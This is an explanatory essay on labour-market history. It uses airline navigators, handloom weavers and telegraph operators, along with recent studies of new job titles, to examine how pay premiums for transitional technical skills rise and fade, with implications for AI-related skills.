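# What Short-Lived Technical Jobs Suggest About Pay for AI Skills

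## What transitional technical jobs are and how their pay is measured

A transitional technical job is one that exists because a new technology does part of a task and requires a skilled person to do the rest, and that later shrinks or disappears. Many people now earn high pay for skills of this kind with AI systems, such as writing instructions for them or checking their output, and nobody knows how long that pay will last. Earlier transitional jobs provide some of the limited evidence on this question.

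The airline flight navigator is a clear example of a transitional technical job. By the 1940s airliners could cross an ocean, but pilots out of range of ground radio could not work out their position from their own seats, so a navigator did it using the stars. According to BALPA, the British pilots' union, this took more than ten minutes of calculation, then three two-minute sightings through a sextant in the cockpit roof, and the resulting position was already fifteen minutes old. In late 1945 American airlines typically paid a fully qualified navigator $325 a month to start and up to $500 later, according to Wood, Pearlman and colleagues (1946) in *Duties, Qualifications, Earnings, and Working Conditions*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin. By 1961 the 50 longest-serving navigators at Trans World Airlines (TWA) earned about $1,290 a month. That figure is calculated from severance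 sums in the *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1961) by Emergency Board No. 140, three men President Kennedy had asked to investigate a labor dispute at the airline. TWA was then testing Doppler, a device that measured the plane's track and ground speed and that pilots could operate themselves. Some years later the navigators were gone. In AOPA's *Proficient Pilot* column, a pilot who joined TWA soon afterwards recalls not knowing that the jets he flew across the Atlantic still had an opening for the sextant.

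A transitional technical job is easily confused with an old craft that a machine destroys, but technology both creates and ends the transitional job. Aviation technology did this to the navigator's job within one working life. The hand compositor's job, by contrast, existed long before the machine that ended it. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926) describes typesetting in 1887 as essentially the art of the sixteenth century. The linotype, a machine that casts type from a keyboard, then took over much of the work. The distinction can blur, because an old craft may boom for a while when a machine speeds up the step before it, and that boom behaves like a transitional job.

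Transitional jobs can also be confused with new jobs that last. Pilots and flight attendants came out of the same technology as navigators, and in May 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 99,300 people in the group that covers airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers, along with 130,110 flight attendants. Median pay for airline and commercial pilots was $198,100 that year, according to the agency's *Airline and Commercial Pilots* page. Other new jobs have lasted too. Economists use the term new work for occupational titles that appear for the first time in the Census Bureau's list of jobs, and the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs new since 1970. The list may miss jobs that appear and disappear within a few years, because the Census Bureau adds a title only once enough people report it.

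### Why the label comes afterwards

It is easy to call a job transitional once it has gone. In 1946, when the airlines employed only a few hundred navigators, Wood and colleagues warned young people that technology might eliminate the job from flight crews. They were right about the direction, but *Employment Requirements and Changing Occupational Structure in Civil Aviation* (Luskin, 1964) reports that the scheduled airlines still had about 400 navigators in 1960. Someone who ignored the warning could have had fifteen good years in the job.

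In 1961 it was still unclear whether Doppler would leave navigators enough work to justify the job. The navigators' union asked for a contract clause that would keep a navigator on every flight that needed a navigator's traditional work, whatever equipment the pilots had. Emergency Board No. 140 advised against the clause because developments in air navigation "cannot now be even remotely foreseen." Doppler's record gave reason to doubt that it could replace navigators. Time's *Errors in the Air* describes a long series of tests in which a quarter of the aircraft flew more than 40 miles from the positions on their Dopplers. A former Pan Am pilot recalls in Jetwhine (2024) that the airline was dismissing its navigators in 1968, then had to send its 200 most junior pilots to navigator school in 1969 because the regulator suddenly required navigators again on some Pacific flights.

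Calling a current job transitional is a prediction that it will end. Historical cases can also mislead, because choosing them in hindsight includes the jobs that ended and leaves out those that seemed just as likely to end but survived.

### Measuring the extra pay

A skill premium is the extra pay a skill earns over comparable work without it, so its size depends on which work is treated as comparable. In late 1945, one international airline paid new navigators $325 a month and new co-pilots $250, a premium of 30%. But its co-pilots could rise to $500, the navigators' usual ceiling, so there was no premium at the top of the two pay scales. Co-pilots could then hope to become captains at $850 to $1,100, which was a good reason to accept modest pay for a few years. Stewards on international flights earned about $170 to $235, roughly half what navigators made, so the premium over stewards was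 about 100%.

Economists usually state pay gaps in log points. One log point is a difference of 0.01 between the natural logarithms of two wages. For small gaps, a log point is close to one percent, so a 2% gap is 1.98 log points. The difference is greater for larger gaps. A 20% gap is 18.2 log points, and a doubling of pay is 69.3. Log points are useful because they add up. If pay rises 20 log points and then falls 20, it returns to its starting level, whereas a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves it 4% lower.

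Part of a premium may be scarcity rent, meaning pay that exists only because few people yet have the skill. Suppose ordinary work pays $1,000 a month, people need $1,100 to make up for the cost of learning the skill, and employers currently pay $1,400. The premium is $400 and the scarcity rent is $300. As more people learn the skill, competition can remove the $300, but it cannot remove the other $100 for long because nobody would then bother to learn the skill.

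The size and duration of the rent depend on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of people offering a skill when its pay rises by one percent. If employers want 30% more people and the elasticity is 3, pay has to rise by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, pay has to rise by about 60%. Supply is more elastic for a skill people can learn in a short online course than for one that takes ten years of training.

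Airline navigators were well paid in 1946 even though their skill was plentiful. The armed forces had about 35,000 navigators in the last months of the war, and the airlines had only a few hundred jobs for them. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, argue that expertise earns a market reward only if it is both necessary for something people buy and scarce. Navigation was necessary but not scarce. Union contracts, wartime wage controls and the airlines' strict hiring standards probably kept pay up, since Wood and colleagues note that bargaining and regulation had largely standardized airline wages. High pay in a new technical job is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the skill is rare.

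On the buyers' side, elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases of a product rise when its price falls. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5; if it raises them by 20%, the elasticity is 2. This determines whether a machine that saves labor also cuts jobs. Barnett pointed out that a product's price nearly always falls by a smaller percentage than its labor cost, because the machine itself costs money and the materials cost the same as before. If wages make up half the price of a product and a machine halves the labor in each unit, the price drops by only a quarter, even if the machine is free and the maker passes on the whole saving. With an elasticity of one, total spending stays the same, so sales rise by a third, and the trade still needs a third fewer workers. Sales would have to double to keep everyone employed.

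### Three reasons a job may pay more

A job may pay more because its skills are scarce, or because it attracts abler people who would have earned more anywhere. Autor and colleagues found that Americans in new work earned 15.6 log points more than other workers in 2011–2023, but only 1.8 log points more than people of similar age and education in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. The gap shrinks mostly because new job titles cluster in well-paid occupations. The four economists concede that even the remaining 1.8 log points may partly reflect ability that the data do not record.

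The remaining reason is compensation for a short or risky career. Suppose someone who can earn $1,000 a month in steady work is considering a job that will probably last five years and be followed by a year of unpaid retraining. That year costs them $12,000 in lost pay, or $200 for each month of the five-year job. Ignoring interest, the job therefore has to pay $1,200 a month to match the steady one. The worker is no better off at that wage, even though it is 20% higher.

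Compensation for the risk of losing a job need not come through wages. TWA's navigators had a right to severance pay from about 1950, and the 1959 contract raised the maximum from seven months' pay to ten. In 1961 the company argued that navigators deserved less generous terms than flight engineers because they had long been warned that their work might end. Emergency Board No. 140 rejected this argument, reasoning that an expected job loss hurts no less than an unexpected one. An economist might answer that it depends on whether the navigators' wages already included extra pay for the risk, in which case severance would compensate them twice. Nobody at the hearings seems to have measured this, and it would have been difficult because pay records do not show how long people expected their jobs to last.

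A raw pay gap combines the effects of scarcity, ability and risk, which change differently over time. Suppose a job pays 30 log points more than the comparison, with ten from each source. When the skill spreads, the ten points due to scarcity disappear. The ten due to ability go with the worker to the next job, and the ten that compensate for risk last as long as the risk does. Treating the whole gap as scarcity would wrongly predict a fall to zero. Tracking the same person across jobs removes much of the ability component, and tracking one skill over many years shows how fast the scarcity component shrinks. No equally good method exists for the risk component.

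### What a machine can destroy without causing unemployment

Barnett, an economist who studied printers, stonecutters and glass-bottle blowers, gave the clearest account of what workers lose when a machine arrives. He valued the skill in a trade by adding up all the pay above the unskilled wage that its workers would have earned had the machine not come. He discounted future amounts, since a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. He called any loss from that sum displacement of skill, even if every worker was still employed.

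If 1,000 workers each earn $200 a year more than an unskilled laborer and have ten years of work ahead of them, their skill is worth $2 million before discounting. If a machine then makes the work easier and the premium falls to $120, that value falls by $800,000. Unemployment figures would not show this loss because all the workers keep their jobs.

The definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Doppler was one of several threats to navigators. Ground radio had already replaced them on the Paris–Rome route in 1953 and on several others by 1958, and from 1970 the Boeing 747 carried inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. Given that history, Doppler cost navigators about a decade of premiums on the ocean routes, rather than the lifetime of premiums that a simple sum would give.

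Barnett's idea also shows that a premium and a job can end at different times, in either order. Navigators were still highly paid when their jobs disappeared. People still work under technology-related job titles that the Census Bureau first listed in the 1970s, but Autor and colleagues find that these jobs now carry almost no premium. A worker can also lose a job while the skill keeps its market value. Emergency Board No. 140 thought this was true of flight engineers, whose skill other employers would still pay for. It concluded that navigators needed severance pay more because there would be no market for their skill.

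### The forces that move the premium

Pay in a transitional job rises when the work is a bottleneck task, the step that limits total output because the steps around it have become cheap or fast. For example, an airliner that could reach Europe overnight was of little use until someone could work out its position.

Pay then falls for several reasons. More people learn the skill, as 35,000 did in wartime. Standardization also makes the technology uniform and easy enough for ordinary workers to use. Early versions of Loran, a system that fixes position from distant radio signals, required special training and usually a navigator, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation. By 1961, TWA had put Loran at the pilots' stations. Further automation can remove the human step, as inertial navigation largely did.

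Rules and growing demand can keep a job going after technology alone would have ended it. Federal regulations required a certificated navigator wherever the pilots could not get a reliable position from their own seats for more than an hour, so an airline could not drop the job just because it believed its new equipment was good enough. Between 1947 and 1960, the distance that passengers flew on scheduled airlines rose by 390%, and the number of flight attendants rose by about 160%. This growth helped navigators less than one might expect, because a navigator served a whole plane, however many people were in it. Luskin estimated that one large jet could do the work of three and a half of the older DC-7s. From 1957 to 1960, the American international airlines carried 41% more traffic while their fleet shrank from 170 aircraft to 156.

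## How automating one step raises pay in the next: handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. British inventors mechanized spinning in the late eighteenth century, a generation before weaving machines became practical. In between, people who wove by hand at home earned unusually high pay for about twenty years, but by the 1830s most of them were poor.

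In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the figure at 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's 1780 spinning mule, 1,000 by about 1790 and 300 by about 1795. Weaving changed little meanwhile. For every yard of a common cotton cloth, the weaver still had to send the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, across the loom about 3,000 times. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, weaving became the bottleneck, and manufacturers had to compete for weavers. For a few decades, this old craft resembled a transitional technical job.

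### A two-step example

Suppose a piece of cloth sells for 100 pence, with 60 going to the spinners and 40 to the weaver, and 100 weavers each make one piece a week. A machine then cuts the cost of yarn from 60 pence to 10. Output cannot rise yet because there are still only 100 weavers, so buyers keep paying 100 pence a piece. After buying yarn, a manufacturer now has 90 pence left per piece instead of 40. A manufacturer who offers a weaver 50 pence will lose that weaver to a rival who offers 60, and the bidding can continue until weavers earn about 90 pence a piece, up from 40, without weaving any faster.

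High pay then draws in new weavers, who make more cloth, and sellers have to cut the price to sell it all. For example, buyers might take 150 pieces a week at 75 pence each, or 200 at 50 pence.

| | Weavers | Price of a piece (pence) | Yarn (pence) | Left for the weaver (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spinning machine | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Just after it arrives | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
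| After 50 people join | 150 | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| After 100 people join | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

With 200 weavers, pay is back at 40 pence and cloth costs 50 pence less. That is the amount the machine saved on yarn, so the whole gain has passed to the buyers. The weavers' extra pay was a scarcity rent, which lasted only until enough people had become weavers. It also depended on competition among manufacturers, who could have kept the extra 50 pence if they had all agreed to pay no more than 40. Recent models of bottleneck tasks under AI use similar reasoning.

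### What the weavers earned

The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, measured the real boom in two ways. He collected what people at the time reported weavers earning in a week, and he also worked out their income from prices. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth from the weaver's cottage and paid by the piece. The weaver therefore received whatever remained of the cloth's price after the yarn and the manufacturer's own costs and income:

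weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

To estimate weekly output, Allen used a standard cotton called printer's cloth. A piece was 29 yards long with 84 crosswise threads to the inch, so it took 87,696 picks, or passes of the shuttle. A good weaver made about 100 picks a minute but spent roughly 35% of the time setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so the average was 65. In a week of 47.5 working hours, that comes to 2.1 pieces.

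In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about as much as a building laborer. Weavers of coarse cloth were paid well around 1780, at the start of the cotton boom, but by the late 1780s weavers' calculated incomes were close to laborers' pay again. They rose sharply in the late 1790s and stayed above laborers' pay for about twenty years, apart from a brief drop after war with France resumed in 1803. Allen writes that weavers in this golden age earned two or three times as much as laborers. The number of weavers peaked at almost a quarter of a million around 1810–20, and Allen estimates that one British man in ten was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century.

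The dates of the boom are less certain than its existence. Acemoglu and Johnson place the golden age earlier, from about 1780 to 1800, and mention a suggestion that weavers then earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Pay varied with the cloth, the town and the weaver's speed, so a single series leaves out much of the variation. If Allen's price calculation is right, the surge came more than ten years after yarn prices began to fall. The number of weavers may at first have grown as fast as the yarn supply, since there were already 108,000 weavers in 1788.

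### Why a slow loom was worth buying

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped to bring about the machine that replaced them. In the two-step example, a machine that can weave a piece for 60 pence saves a manufacturer money if weavers cost 65 or 90 pence a piece, but not if they cost 40. The more weavers earn, the less efficient a machine can be and still be worth buying, and less efficient machines cost less to develop.

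The first power looms worked poorly. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, proposed mechanical weaving in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without producing a profitable loom. William Horrocks of Stockport, near Manchester, started work on the problem in 1795 and patented an improved design in 1803. His loom averaged 35 picks a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver.

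Three things made up for the slow speed. A factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than a handloom weaver earned. The third was the dressing machine, which Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, patented in the same year. It coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, a job that had repeatedly interrupted weaving. One weaver with an assistant could then run two looms instead of one.

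To find out how fast a power loom had to be, Allen took a mill with 100 looms, using cost data that the economic historian John Lyons had assembled from firms' accounts and industry manuals. The building, steam engine and machines cost £4,531. Allen then calculated the rate of return r over ten years, using average prices for 1800–14:

K = Σ (pq − C) / (1 + r)^t, summed over years t = 1 to 10

K is the cost of the mill, p is the price of a piece of cloth, q is the number of pieces woven in a year, and C is the yearly running cost, including yarn. A faster loom raises q, while the weavers' wages stay the same. Investors at the time expected a return of 10–15%.

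In Allen's model, the mill with a dressing machine returned −11% at 30 picks a minute, 10% at 36 and 15% at 38. Without a dressing machine, it returned −32% even at 39 picks. Allen counts it in the model's favor that the threshold speed is so close to the 35 picks of Horrocks's actual loom. The match is encouraging, but Allen projected much of the cost data backwards from 1815 or later, so some of the precision may be luck.

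He then asked what would have happened if weavers had earned only a building laborer's wage. At that wage, the income formula gives a price of 249 pence for a piece of printer's cloth, instead of the actual average of 279. Power-loom cloth had to sell at the same price as handwoven cloth, so the mill's revenue would have fallen too. To earn a normal return at the lower price, a power loom would have had to run at about 64 picks a minute with a dressing machine, or about 80 without one.

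A price cut of 11% has such a large effect because yarn cost about 189 pence a piece, and a mill had to buy it just as a handloom manufacturer did. That left 90 pence to cover weaving and everything else, and the lower price leaves only 60. A mill running 72 hours a week at 38 picks weaves about 9,400 pieces a year and has to clear about £900 above its running costs to return 15%. Taking 30 pence off each piece reduces its revenue by about £1,170 a year, so it no longer covers even its running costs.

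The same premium of 30 pence per piece gives a rough estimate of how much more weavers earned than laborers. At 2.1 pieces a week, the premium came to 63 pence. A weaver had 90 pence per piece left after paying for yarn, so weekly income was at most about 190 pence. Subtracting the premium leaves at most about 127 pence for a laborer's pay, which means weavers earned at least about 50% more on average in 1800–14. This is consistent with weavers earning two or three times a laborer's pay in the best years, but does not confirm it.

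Allen dates a speed of 64 picks to 1822, nearly twenty years after Horrocks's patent. In his own history of the looms, improved versions of Horrocks's design reached about 65 in the first two decades of the century, which would shorten the delay by a few years. More importantly, mills that already used power looms did much of the work of making them faster. Without the weavers' high pay there would have been no such mills to pay for the improvements, and Allen concludes that the invention "might never have happened." His calculation doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Cartwright began in 1784, more than ten years before the main surge in weavers' pay, and spent a fortune with no prospect of a return. Weavers of coarse cloth had recently been earning well, so high pay may have influenced even him, but Allen describes him as inspired by clockwork figures.

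Ulster offers a comparison from outside the model. It had a large linen industry, and power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small changes. Power looms had already driven Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business, but in the 1840s Ulster's manufacturers still had their linen woven by hand. A man there would weave for a shilling a day. The Famine then killed or drove out much of Ireland's workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers started to buy power looms. Ignorance of the machine cannot explain the delay, because Ulster was closely tied to Britain. The power loom already existed, so the case is better evidence of when firms adopt a machine than of why someone invents it. In 1862 Ulster's power looms still wove mainly the coarser linens, which suggests that technical limits also mattered.

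### Whether high wages drove the inventions

Allen has similarly argued that high pay for women who spun by hand led to the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine with several spindles. This part of his account has drawn the heaviest criticism. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, built a long series of hand spinners' pay from account books and other sources and found no high-wage economy in spinning.

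Allen (2018) replied to an earlier version of their paper with *Spinning their Wheels*. He agreed that most spinners earned very little but said this was because they worked part-time, and his model assumes that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time. He argued that an employer deciding whether to buy a machine would care about pay per hour, and the records do not give hours. He also objected that many of the output figures come from spinning schools and charity schemes, whose workers were there because they could not spin well or could not support themselves. Finally, he disputed that low pay could itself have been a reason to mechanize, because the less women were paid, the less an employer would save by buying a machine that reduced the need for their labor.

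Humphries and Schneider point out in *Losing the Thread* that employers paid spinners by the pound of yarn, so a pound cost the employer the same whether it took one day or two to spin. If a shortage of spinners had led to the jenny, the rate per pound should have risen beforehand, but they found no boom around 1760 in 2,187 recorded rates. They also note that Allen had dropped a figure of 12 pence a day for about 1770, and that without it his own series is flat from 1750 to 1779. They suggest that the inventors instead wanted to get more yarn out of children. In an early description, adults struggle with the awkward posture the jenny required, while children of nine to twelve work it easily.

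Humphries and Schneider are more convincing on the timing of the spinning inventions, because the rate per pound is the cost an employer would have wanted to cut. Allen's point about part-time work explains why spinners were poor, but it does not show that the cost of yarn rose just before the jenny. This dispute does not weaken the case for the weavers' boom, which the reported earnings and the price calculation both support. Both sides also agree that the power loom cut costs partly by replacing well-paid men with low-paid women.

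*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) compares the 41 counties of England and finds that the textile industry grew where wages had been low in the 1760s and where mechanics and toolmakers were plentiful. Together with access to markets, these two factors explain about 70% of the variation in the share of men working in textiles in 1831. A county with wages 1% higher had a textile share about 6% lower. If expensive labor had been the main reason to mechanize, the high-wage south should have led, but it lost its textile industry.

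Weavers could be well paid in 1800 in a county where wages had been low in the 1760s. A mill owner gained most from a power loom where hand weavers were expensive and the women who would tend the machine were cheap, and a poor county with a booming craft had both. So the county comparison does not refute Allen's account of the loom, though it counts against the idea that generally high wages explain where industry grew. The comparison also brings in the supply of people who could build and repair looms, which Allen's model takes for granted. Horrocks needed such people, and high pay for weavers could not supply them.

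There is better evidence on whether scarce labor speeds up the adoption of machines that already exist. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) studies the wars with France of 1793–1815, when the army and navy took 10–14% of British men. It uses old newspapers to track ten farm technologies across more than 10,000 English parishes from 1790 to 1830. Labor-saving machines such as threshers spread faster where recruitment was heavier, but machines that did not save labor, such as turnip cutters, did not.

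Farmers in busy, prosperous places might have bought more machines anyway, so the researchers also used an accident of geography. Warships recruited their own crews, often by force, and the largest could anchor only at certain points on the coast. Coastal parishes closer to these anchorages lost more men and adopted more labor-saving machines. The effect was larger where trained blacksmiths, watchmakers and millwrights were plentiful, so skill may have mattered as well as the shortage of labor.

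If wages were not the main spur to invention, the explanation of the weavers' boom still holds, because it depends on cheap yarn and competition for weavers. The break-even calculation also still explains when a loom was worth buying. Weavers' high pay made a loom half as fast as a good weaver worth installing around 1803, whatever had led Cartwright and Horrocks to work on it. Allen's stronger claim, that there might have been no power loom without the boom, does depend on wages as the spur, and it is the weakest part of his case. For other skills, a large pay premium is therefore better evidence that employers will buy a mediocre substitute early than that somebody will invent one.

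### How the premium ended

Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to a series that the statistician George Wood published in 1910 and that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Cotton factory workers' earnings barely changed, going from 121 pence to 124. Weavers therefore went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to about a fifth less. Allen dates the collapse to the 1820s, when weavers' pay did fall further, but on Wood's figures they had already lost their premium over factory workers by then.

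A parliamentary committee in 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. By the 1830s, people commonly described weavers as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less than they had once earned in four days.

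Few handloom weavers left the trade. There were about 240,000 in 1820 and still about 250,000 in 1834. Some disliked the discipline of factory work, but Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Spinning, the obvious alternative, already ran on machines, and factories did not expand quickly enough in the first two decades of the 1800s to take many weavers. Pay across the economy was roughly flat. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related work, and that workers also need the power to bargain for a share of the gains. Spinning machines had led to that kind of hiring for weavers in the 1780s and 1790s, but there was no similar boom in the next step of production when the power loom arrived.

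This surprised economists too. After riots in 1779, workers largely stopped resisting spinning machines, because weaving soon employed the people they displaced. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, although no document proves it.

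Their own figures make it hard to blame the power loom, as they do, for the collapse before 1820. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. At 65 picks a minute and 72 hours a week, the looms of 1820 could have done the work of about 21,000 good handloom weavers, less than a tenth of the number then working. Weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start, and the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. After 1815 the army and navy also shrank by more than 200,000 men, many of whom must have needed work. The power loom probably kept pay from recovering in the 1820s, but new weavers had probably removed most of the premium by then.

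## How a premium shrinks as more people learn the skill

Competition from newcomers removes the premium on other skills much as it did in handloom weaving, but the speed varies widely. It depends largely on how long the skill takes to learn and how many people already have a similar one.

Suppose a new technology makes employers want 30% more people with a certain skill at the current wage, and each 1% rise in pay reduces the number they want by 1%. If nobody outside the trade can do the work yet, employers bid pay up by about 30%, at which point they no longer want the extra people. Now suppose workers in neighboring trades can switch, and each 1% rise in pay brings in 2% more of them. Pay then rises by only about 10%, because at that wage employers want 20% more people and 20% more are available. In either case, the premium shrinks over the following years as newcomers learn the skill from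 scratch, but it starts much smaller where workers can switch from neighboring trades.

Newcomers also have to judge how long the premium will last. Suppose it is $300 a month today and will fall steadily to zero over five years, while training costs $5,000 in fees and lost pay. Someone who starts work today will collect $9,000 in extra pay. Someone who starts in a year will collect $5,760, just over the training cost, and someone who starts in two years will collect only $3,240. But the premium will still be $180 a month at that point, and a person who assumes it will stay at that level for five years will expect to collect $10,800. People can therefore keep training for the job after it has stopped being worthwhile.

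### The average premium on new job titles

The broadest evidence on how quickly such premiums fade comes from Autor and colleagues, who compared the pay of people in new and old job titles. The Census Bureau classifies people's answers about their work using an index of about 35,000 titles, and it adds new ones roughly every ten years. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

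People describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words, so the researchers had to match each answer to a title. They corrected the spelling, compared the answer with every title in the same detailed occupation and chose the most similar one. For the 2011–2023 surveys, they scored similarity by how many three-letter fragments two phrases share. For the 1940 and 1950 censuses, they used a language model that turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They counted a match to a new title only if it scored at least 0.5 in the recent data or 0.7 in the older data, and treated weaker matches as old work. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify which new titles were linked to technology, and agreed with 95 of the 100 labels they checked by hand.

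They then estimated the premium with a regression on 18.4 million workers:

ln w = α_t + β·New + x′π + γ_j + λ_k + κ_c + ε

Here w is a worker's annual earnings, and New equals 1 if the worker has a new title and 0 otherwise. The other terms control for survey year (α_t), occupation (γ_j), industry (λ_k) and county (κ_c), as well as age, education, sex, race, self-employment and urban residence (x). The coefficient β is the premium on new work after these controls. Because earnings are annual and the controls do not include hours, some of β could reflect longer hours instead of higher hourly pay.

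The raw gap of 15.6 log points falls to 1.8 after controls, and controlling for occupation alone brings it down to 2.7. The final gap is 3.8 log points for technology-linked titles and 1.0 for other new titles. The same method gives a gap of 1.4 log points for 1950, with 2.2 for technology-linked titles and 0.6 for the rest, so average premiums were small then too.

Newer titles have a larger premium. The table groups titles by vintage, economists' term for the period in which a title first appeared, and gives each group's premium in 2011–2023, in log points, relative to jobs that existed before 1970.

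| Vintage | All new titles | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

If ageing alone explains these differences, and each vintage dates from the middle of its period, the technology-linked premium falls by about a quarter of a log point a year and would take more than thirty years to disappear. A constant premium decay rate, meaning the share of a premium lost each year, fits these figures poorly, because the premium would have to shrink by about 4% a year between the two newer vintages and about 17% a year between the two older ones.

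Autor's examples of this ageing, in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026), are driving a car and using a word processor, which were once scarce skills. The survey data cannot show how much of the decline comes from more people learning a skill and how much from employers wanting it less. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo put more weight on the technology itself becoming standard.

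### Why the averages look so small

A premium of 1.8 log points is tiny compared with that of the weavers, who earned two or three times as much as building laborers in their best years. Much of the difference comes from how the premiums are calculated. With no controls except the survey year, people in technology-linked titles from 2000–2018 earned about twice as much as people in jobs that existed before 1970 (a gap of about 70 log points). With all the controls, they earned less than 10% more. The weavers' premium is more comparable to the first of these figures.

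The controls may also remove some of the effect of real scarcity on pay. If a technology raises pay for both old and new titles in an occupation, the occupation control absorbs the gain. The average also combines AI specialists with conference planners, and people who took up a title when it was new with people who took it up fifteen years later. Historians remember the weavers partly because their pay was so unusual.

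The premium's decline as titles age also depends on the controls. Without them, titles from the 1970s have the largest pay gap of the three vintages, at 18 log points, and those from 2000–2018 have the smallest, at 14. The older titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations, so the premium fades only relative to other people in the same line of work. Someone who entered a new type of job in the 1970s may have lost an advantage over close colleagues and still be well paid.

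A more serious problem is that all three vintages come from the same recent surveys, which can't show whether titles from the 1970s paid well when they were new. Autor and colleagues point out that the premium is smaller for older titles in both the technology-linked group and the other group, and they see no reason why newer titles would be inherently better paid in both. That makes ageing the more likely explanation, but a change that affected all new jobs after 2000 could produce the same pattern. For example, employers might have become more willing to give new titles to their best-paid specialists.

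Short-lived jobs are especially likely to be missing from some periods, because the Census Bureau added few titles in 1990 and 2010. A job that appeared in 2001 and was gone by 2008 may never have entered the list. People who earned well with Flash, a defunct web animation tool, and then changed jobs are now counted under their later jobs. The figures therefore cover titles that lasted long enough to be listed, and pay probably fell faster in many that did not.

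The researchers followed 1.8 million people from the 1940 census to the 1950 census to test whether the premium exists only because more able people choose new work. Among those in new work in 1940, 19% were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7% of the others. With the full set of controls, people in new work in 1950 earned 3.6 log points more than others. People who had been in new work in 1940 earned another 1.0 log points more, whatever they were doing in 1950.

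The researchers controlled for pay in 1940, which should reflect much of a person's ability. The lasting benefit of earlier new work then fell to 0.66 log points, with a standard error of 0.34, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. They provisionally interpret the remaining benefit as a return to skills people had gained. The NBER summary presents the same result as evidence of durable expertise rather than selection, but the estimate is too small and uncertain to support that.

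The linked workers were also unusual. Before most of the controls were added, their premium for current new work was 5.1 log points, compared with 2.8 for all workers. The linking method relies on surnames, so it follows men more reliably than women. The 1950 earnings records are correct in only about 70–75% of cases, so the researchers removed the lowest tenth of earnings in each occupation to reduce the effect of errors.

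Workers who enter new kinds of work may keep some of their advantage by changing specialties as their original skill loses value. People in new work in 1940 were 1.3 percentage points more likely than comparable workers to later hold a title that first appeared in the 1940s. Only 4.9% of workers held such a title.

### Telegraph operators

Telegraph operators' pay fell for several reasons over more than fifty years. Operators sent messages by tapping a key in Morse code and received them by ear, writing out the words as the clicks arrived. *My Sisters Telegraphic* (Jepsen, 2000) compares mid-nineteenth-century operators to modern programmers, because a rapidly growing industry suddenly needed people with technical skills.

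*19th Century Telegraphers* (Haynes, 1992), a review of Edwin Gabler's history of the occupation, reports that telegraph jobs were plentiful from the 1840s to the 1860s. Commercial telegraph schools then spread and trained more operators than the industry needed. According to Haynes, the schools attracted rural young people with promises of high pay, although telegraphers earned about as much as skilled manual workers. Western Union, the largest telegraph company, also opened a school for women in New York in 1869 and hired many women, often at lower pay than men.

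Telegraph operators' pay fell while demand for telegrams grew. Western Union carried 18.7 million messages in 1876 and 41.2 million in 1883, and its net revenue rose from $3.4 million to $7.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor's *Investigation of Western Union and Postal Telegraph-Cable Companies* (1909), a report to the US Senate. If operators had been scarce, their pay should have risen, but the company cut wages and lengthened hours, as Shoeleather History Project's *Jay Gould Octopus of the Wires* (2013) recounts. In July 1883 the operators went on strike for a 15% raise to help recover what they had been losing since 1875, but the strike failed within a month.

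The flood of new operators made these cuts possible, but employers' power over pay probably mattered too. The weavers' boom depended on manufacturers outbidding one another, whereas telegraph operators had few companies to choose from. In 1908 commercial operators still had practically the same two employers everywhere, Western Union and the Postal Telegraph-Cable Company. Brokers who leased private telegraph lines offered an alternative, and one large firm paid its Chicago operators between $102 and $150 a month when Western Union's average in the city was $69. The firm may have picked the fastest operators, so the gap probably reflects ability as well as competition.

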